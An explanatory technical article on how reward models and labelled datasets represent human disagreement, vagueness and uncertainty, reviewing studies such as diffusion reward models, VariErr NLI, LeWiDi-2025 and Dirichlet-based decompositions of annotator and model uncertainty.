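*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that doesn't assume a shape for the distribution of scores. The model gradually turns random noise into a score for the response, as image generators turn noise into pictures. Repeating this 32 times gives a set of scores that can form several clusters.

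They report that annotators' judgements formed separated clusters on 37% of MultiPref pairs. With only four annotators per pair, such clusters are weak evidence of real groups. Suppose the population's answers on a five-point scale have a single peak, with shares of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. In 39% of random samples of four people, at least one level between the lowest and highest answers would be empty. If such a gap counts as a separation, chance alone could explain the 37%.

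The better evidence comes from comparing the model's scores with repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2. For helpfulness, the average distance between the two distributions was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every response. For correctness, the baseline did slightly better on two of the three distance measures. The model produced separated clusters more often when raters disagreed, doing so for 63% of responses with both low and high ratings, but it also produced them for 38% of responses on which raters largely agreed, with ratings at most one point apart.

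The spread of the model's scores also reflects uncertainty about facts. Wang and colleagues had the model choose the best of several answers to mathematics problems, then withheld the 30% of choices where the top two answers' scores overlapped most. Accuracy rose from 50.8% to 57.0% on the remaining choices. Mathematics problems have right answers, so the overlap was a sign that the model might be wrong, not that people have different tastes.

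### Training an assistant on one score

The designs recover different things.

| Reward model | Spread of opinion | Strength of preference |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, trained on vote shares | Combined with strength in one margin | Combined with spread in one margin |
| Calibrated ensemble | The split on each pair, but not which groups exist | No |
| Gaussian, trained on votes | Only relative to the difference in means | Only relative to the spread |
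| Gaussian, trained on "slightly" and "significantly" | Yes, if annotators use the words alike | Yes, on the same condition |
| Gaussian with thresholds | Yes, if the threshold labels reflect people's opinions | Yes, on the scale set by the thresholds |
| Diffusion | Yes, with any number of peaks, but mixed with the model's own doubt | Yes, if it learns from ratings |

Most of this information disappears when the developer trains an assistant, because standard reinforcement learning needs one number per response. Wang and colleagues averaged the sampled scores. Their assistant scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 for assistants trained with two conventional reward models. But with averaging, a response that half of people rate 0 and half rate 4 gets the same reward as one that everybody rates 2.

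A developer can keep some of the information about spread by subtracting a penalty for it from the mean reward. Suppose a brief note has a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and a blander note has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The brief note has the higher mean, but at the 25th percentile it gets −0.35 and the bland one gets 0.16. Fang and colleagues found that choosing responses by a lower percentile gave better results, as judged by a larger reward model. That model also gives a single score, so the experiment can't show whether people with minority tastes were better served. The penalty is sensible if the spread comes from the reward model's uncertainty, but if it comes from disagreement, the developer is choosing inoffensive answers over ones that some people love.

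An ensemble avoids the single score by producing several assistants. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users answers from all of them, choosing the assistant that best fits a user's stated preferences, or picking one at random in proportion to its weight. Random choice keeps the answers varied, but it can give more users an answer they don't want. If 75% of users want the brief note, always writing it satisfies 75% of them, while writing it at random 75% of the time satisfies only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%.

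The assistants may not reproduce the vote shares either, because training also keeps each one close to its starting point. If each assistant writes its reward model's preferred note only 90% of the time, the mixture writes the brief note 70% of the time instead of 75%.

An assistant could ask the user instead of guessing, but common tests can penalise it for asking. Zhang and colleagues used their rating model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark on which a language model judges the responses. In six cases, the request was unclear and an assistant asked for clarification, and its response lost in five of them.

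## Recording uncertainty, disagreement and vagueness separately

A reward model can only learn to separate strength of preference from disagreement if its training data separates them, and the same is true of doubt, disagreement and vagueness. Averaging labels hides these differences, so the developer has to record them when collecting labels and keep them in the training data.

### A form with three fields

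Suppose ten people judge the statement "this reply is rude", and each fills in three fields:

- **Verdict:** rude, not rude, borderline, or can't tell.
- **Stability:** the chance that they would give the same verdict after reading the whole thread.
- **Reason:** one sentence.

Annotators choose "borderline" if they know enough about the reply and still find it a borderline case, and "can't tell" if they are missing information. In the second field, they give a credence about something the developer can check by showing the thread to some of the annotators. If the question were "How rude is it, in per cent?" instead, some people would give a degree of rudeness and others a probability that the reply is rude.

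If the developer codes "rude" as 1, "not rude" as 0 and the other two verdicts as 0.5, all three invented replies get a label of 0.5.

| Reply | Verdicts | Typical stability | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong. Read the manual." | 5 rude, 5 not rude | 95% | "Needlessly harsh" or "Blunt, but it's help" |
| "As I said, it's on page two." | 10 borderline | 90% | "A bit curt" |
| "Nice work, genius." | 10 can't tell | 10% | "Are they friends?" |

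A moderator should open the thread for the third reply. This wouldn't help with the other two, where the moderator has to decide whose standards to follow or how strict to be about curtness.

The developer can train on these answers with ordinary cross-entropy. If each of the four verdicts is a class, the soft labels are (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), which the loss treats as different targets. Annotators may tick "borderline" to avoid a decision, so the developer should mix in some replies that are obviously rude or obviously polite.

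### Confidence, "borderline" and "don't know"

Existing datasets use parts of such a form. In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023), each annotator gives a label, a confidence from 0 to 1 and, optionally, a second most likely label. The researchers calibrate the confidences, turn each person's answers into a soft label and merge the results. Asking for confidence can reduce the number of annotators needed. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* used six annotators per photograph, who gave probabilities, while an earlier dataset of similar photographs used 51, who each cast one vote. As with the ambiguous digits, the developer should store the individual answers as well as the merged label.

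Datasets also need to record explicit "don't know" answers separately. Klugmann and Kondermann (2025), in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, propose a measure of ambiguity that treats "can't solve" differently from a split between ordinary classes. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses the rate of "unknown" answers as a proxy for disagreement. This proxy gives an example the highest possible disagreement when every annotator answers "unknown", even though they all agree.

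Another way to isolate vagueness is to tell annotators all the relevant facts. In *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*, Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025) used ratings of statements such as "Tom had his birthday recently" from people who knew the birthday was one day ago. They had 100 people rate each of 168 combinations of event, expression and elapsed time, and rescaled the answers to between 0 and 1. No rater could be unsure about the date, so a middling answer had to come from the vagueness of the wording. The researchers still treat the numbers as probabilities because, like other epistemicists, they assume a hidden boundary. A degree theorist could use the same ratings as degrees of truth, so the ratings can't settle what vagueness is.

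### A second round to find mistakes

None of these fields shows whether a dissenting annotator made a mistake. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) looked for mistakes by asking annotators to review their own work. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI as entailment, neutral or contradiction, with more than one label allowed, and wrote a sentence explaining each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations without names and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if everyone who gave it rejects their own explanation.

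According to one text, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis was that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator had labeled this a contradiction because the price in the text was in cents, not dollars. In the second round, the same annotator rejected that explanation, presumably because a minimum price doesn't limit the maximum. Two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation, so a majority vote of those three would have kept the mistake.

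Annotators withdrew 221 of their 1,933 explanations, which left 129 of the 878 different labels without support. The paper also reports self-identified errors in 188 of the 500 items. That count must include items where a label lost one explanation but kept another, because 129 labels can't be spread over 188 items. The labels that kept support still averaged 1.5 per item, so much of the variation remained. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and to 0.69 when peers decided which explanations to keep. Some of that last rise is automatic, since peer review removes labels that other people disagree with.

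Withdrawing a label doesn't prove it was a mistake either, because a good argument for another reading might have changed the annotator's mind. The definition also makes popular labels hard to overturn, since a label that all four people chose counts as an error only if all four withdraw it.

The researchers then tested ways of finding the errors without asking the original annotators. Each method ranked the labels from most to least suspicious. Of the top 100, 46 were errors when GPT-4 judged the explanations, 47 when the ranking used the other annotators' approvals, and only 35 when it used how few of ChaosNLI's hundred voters had chosen each label. Rarity is therefore a limited guide to whether a label is wrong. Over the whole ranking, people were clearly better than GPT-4 at finding errors.

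*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models for both rounds, writing the explanations and then judging them. The models wrote explanations for almost every possible label, whereas people had supported an average of 1.76 labels per item. The models gave lower scores when they judged explanations side by side. One Llama model's average score for its own explanations fell from 0.85 when it judged them one at a time to 0.65 when it judged them together. Removing the errors that models found improved a classifier's match to human vote shares more than removing the errors that people found. This is useful for predicting votes, but it doesn't show that the models were better at identifying mistakes, because vote shares also include common mistakes.

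### The 2025 shared task

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that included VariErr NLI as one of four datasets. Entrants predicted the share of annotators who chose each label, and the score was a distance from the real shares, so lower is better. Two systems scored 0.233 and 0.308 but tied for first place because the difference was not statistically significant. Always predicting the most frequent distribution scored 0.595, and random predictions scored 0.676. In a second contest, entrants predicted each annotator's own labels. The best error rate was 0.124, compared with 0.345 for always predicting the most frequent label.

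These scores are weak evidence of how well a system separates mistakes from variation. According to the organisers, the competition used only the first round of labels, before annotators had withdrawn any. But Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (2025), who built the system that scored 0.308, describe the targets in *Uncertain (Mis)Takes at LeWiDi-2025* as acceptance rates after the second round. If the organisers are right, a system could score well by predicting the annotators' mistakes.

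The competition does support two features of the form. Written explanations consistently helped on this dataset, and the three best systems overall predicted individual annotators first and derived the shares from those predictions. Letting annotators accept more than one label is also useful. In an example from Staliūnaitė and Vlachos, a text says that a king built himself a palace "the next year", and the statement to be judged is that building it took only one year. Half the annotators accept "entailment" and three-quarters accept "neutral". The shares add up to 1.25 because some people find both readings reasonable, which would have been hidden if they could choose only one label.

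To find out whether an annotator is consistent, a developer has to ask the same question twice. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide labelling error into the difficulty of the item, lasting differences between annotators, and passing influences such as tiredness. One answer per person isn't enough to tell a lasting difference from a passing influence. A developer could show annotators a few dozen replies again some weeks later to estimate how often they change their verdicts for no reason.

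### Known splits and unknown splits

A label of 0.5 can record an even split among a hundred votes or a guess about a reply that nobody has judged, and the guess is much less reliable. A second-order target preserves this difference by giving a probability to each possible share of votes.

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) does this with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of representing belief about possible shares. The method treats a language model's prediction as a certain number of votes and adds real votes to them. For example, a prediction of 0.5 might count as five votes.

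| Evidence | Estimated share | Typical error | Estimate after one more "rude" vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Prediction, plus 50 "rude" and 50 "not rude" | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.505 |

The next vote is equally hard to predict in both rows, with an entropy of 1 bit. Lail splits that entropy into the average entropy of the possible shares, which measures expected disagreement, and a remainder that measures ignorance of the share. More votes would reduce only the remainder. Expected disagreement is 0.87 bits in the first row and 0.99 in the second, which leaves 0.13 and 0.01 bits of ignorance.

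Lail tested the method against known answers by having a language model predict the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from descriptions of varying detail. The ignorance estimate correlated at 0.66 with the actual error and at only 0.08 with the true spread of the rolls. The model's stated confidence was a much worse guide to its error. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about a die and 0.4 when it contained a weak hint, although the predictions were about equally wrong.

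On ChaosNLI, each item started with between zero and ten votes, and each method chose a tenth of the items for further labelling. Choosing by ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, and choosing by total entropy removed 8.2. Choosing the items with the fewest votes removed 14.3, which is statistically indistinguishable from choosing by ignorance. The model's predictions counted for about five votes on nearly every item, so differences in ignorance came mostly from the vote counts. For many projects, it may be enough to store the number of votes beside each share.

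Second-order outputs also need checking, and *Can we trust our models?* (2026) introduces the term "epistemic calibration" for this. For example, if a model puts 90% of its belief on a range of shares for each reply, the share a large panel gives should fall inside that range for about 90% of replies.

### Splitting a trained model's uncertainty

*Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* applies a similar split to Reddit comments labelled with 28 emotions by three to five people each. The researchers sampled 30 versions of a classifier's last layer during training. The method attributes uncertainty to the comment if every version outputs 0.5, and to the model if half output 1 and half output 0.

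The uncertainty attributed to the comments was higher for emotions that annotators disagreed about. With training on vote shares, the correlation was 0.49 on validation data, against 0.29 for the best competing method, but it fell to 0.34 on the test set. It covered only 23 emotions, and the 95% confidence interval on validation data ran from 0.10 to 0.78. Training on majority labels gave slightly higher correlations, 0.56 on validation data and 0.42 on the test set. The figures compare whole emotions, so they don't show that the method can identify the individual comments that annotators disagree about.

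The part of the uncertainty attributed to the model was worse than total uncertainty at flagging the classifier's mistakes. Using it to choose which comments to label next led to a final accuracy between 8% and 30%, compared with about 45% for choosing at random. Before temperature scaling, the new method's outputs were closer to the annotators' votes than its competitors' outputs were, but scaling reversed the order. After scaling, a plain ensemble of five classifiers was closer to the votes than the new method was before or after scaling.

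The form would still be needed even if this split were perfect. A model trained well on only the averaged labels would output a steady 0.5 for all three replies in the first table. The method would attribute each 0.5 to the comment, whether the panel was divided, the case was borderline or the thread was missing.

### Testing language models on vague and unknown statements

One way to test whether a language model can sort out these cases by itself is to ask it to score a statement's truth, indeterminacy and falsity separately. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) did this with four OpenAI models in *Breaking the Chains of Probability*. They let the three scores add up to any total, and also asked for three probabilities that had to add up to 1. The table shows the average scores for three of their five statements.

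| Statement | Truth | Indeterminacy | Falsity | Indeterminacy when the scores must sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague: John is 1.75 metres tall, therefore he is tall | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Unknown: the number of stars is even | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Paradox: "This sentence is false" | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

The separate scores distinguish the vague statement from the unknown one. They barely distinguish the unknown statement from the paradox, although the paper presents separate scores as a remedy for that confusion. The indeterminacy scores distinguish all three statements better when the scores have to sum to 1.

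The experiment is too small to support much either way. It used 300 calls but only one statement of each kind, so any difference between kinds could come from the particular sentences. The vague example is also an inference, so a model could score it lower for being invalid. All four models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini, are long out of date. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache say that the scores partly reflect the kind of answer the prompt encouraged, and they don't claim to have measured a state inside the models.

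Other experiments test whether models attach stable numbers to words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models for the probability expressed by 11 terms such as "unlikely". The models ranked the terms in the same order as people do, but on average they put "possible" at about 51%, compared with 37% in older studies of people. Each model also turned a number into a word and, in a separate query, turned that word back into a number. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 percentage points on average. Four small models missed by more than 25 points, the error they would get by answering "50" every time.

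Words for degree were less stable. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), Tabach told Claude Haiku 4.5 that architects should spend more time on innovation, varying the word for how much more (such as "slightly" or "drastically"), and recorded the percentage of time it set. Over 6,620 runs, with and without a stated starting level, the starting level usually mattered more than the word. With no starting level, ten words produced five typical answers, and "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50%. With a starting level of 75%, every word led to 80%. Some of this is sensible, because a high starting level leaves less room for an increase. Tabach chose the order of the words without checking it against human judgements, so the study doesn't show how far the model departs from ordinary usage.

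These results are a reason to be careful with written answers. Phrases such as "possibly rude" and "slightly rude" distinguish doubt from degree, but the number a reader attaches to each phrase may differ from the model's.

### When a model settles the meaning itself

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) argues that language models too readily choose one meaning for terms that have several legitimate ones. It distinguishes ambiguity, where a word has separate meanings, from vagueness, where one meaning has unclear boundaries. "Harmful" can mean physically or emotionally harmful, and even "emotionally harmful" has borderline cases. In one of the paper's examples, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to check its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts", a check required by state law.

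Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a model settling meanings differs from a person or institution doing so, because the model does it for huge numbers of users, people tend to take its answer as final, and it usually lacks the published reasoning and right of appeal that a court or agency would provide. They worry that forcing borderline cases into a definite label hides them. The paper is a conceptual argument with examples, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens or how much harm it does. They accept that a model often has to choose one interpretation to be useful.

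Separate outputs would help the school district only partly. With a list of borderline books, librarians would know which ones to review, but they would still need a rule for choosing between the two options the law allows for each book. The benefit is that a named person would make the decision and could be asked to defend it.

### What the extra fields cost

Each VariErr NLI annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second to cover 500 items. With four annotators, that is roughly 20 minutes of work per item, or 16,400 hours for a dataset of 50,000. The quicker parts of the form give much of the benefit. Adding "borderline" and "can't tell" to the verdicts takes very little extra work, and so does storing each person's answer and the number of votes.

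A developer can limit the written reasons and the second round to a random sample of a few hundred items. If most labels near 0.5 in the sample come from missing context, showing annotators the whole thread would be better than modeling their doubt. If most come from firm but opposing verdicts, the developer can reasonably treat the labels in the rest of the dataset as shares of annotators, and the money is better spent on recruiting the right people.

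One number is enough when the labels all measure the same thing and the user would respond the same way whatever the cause. A moderator who can read 200 comments a day and wants to start with those most likely to draw complaints needs only the expected share of readers who would object. A museum checking opening dates needs only a calibrated credence, because it can find any error by looking up the date. One number is not enough when the user needs to know the cause to choose a response. An assistant drafting an answer to "Nice work, genius" could ask whether the two people are friends, but an output of 0.5 doesn't show that this question would help with this reply and not with the other two.
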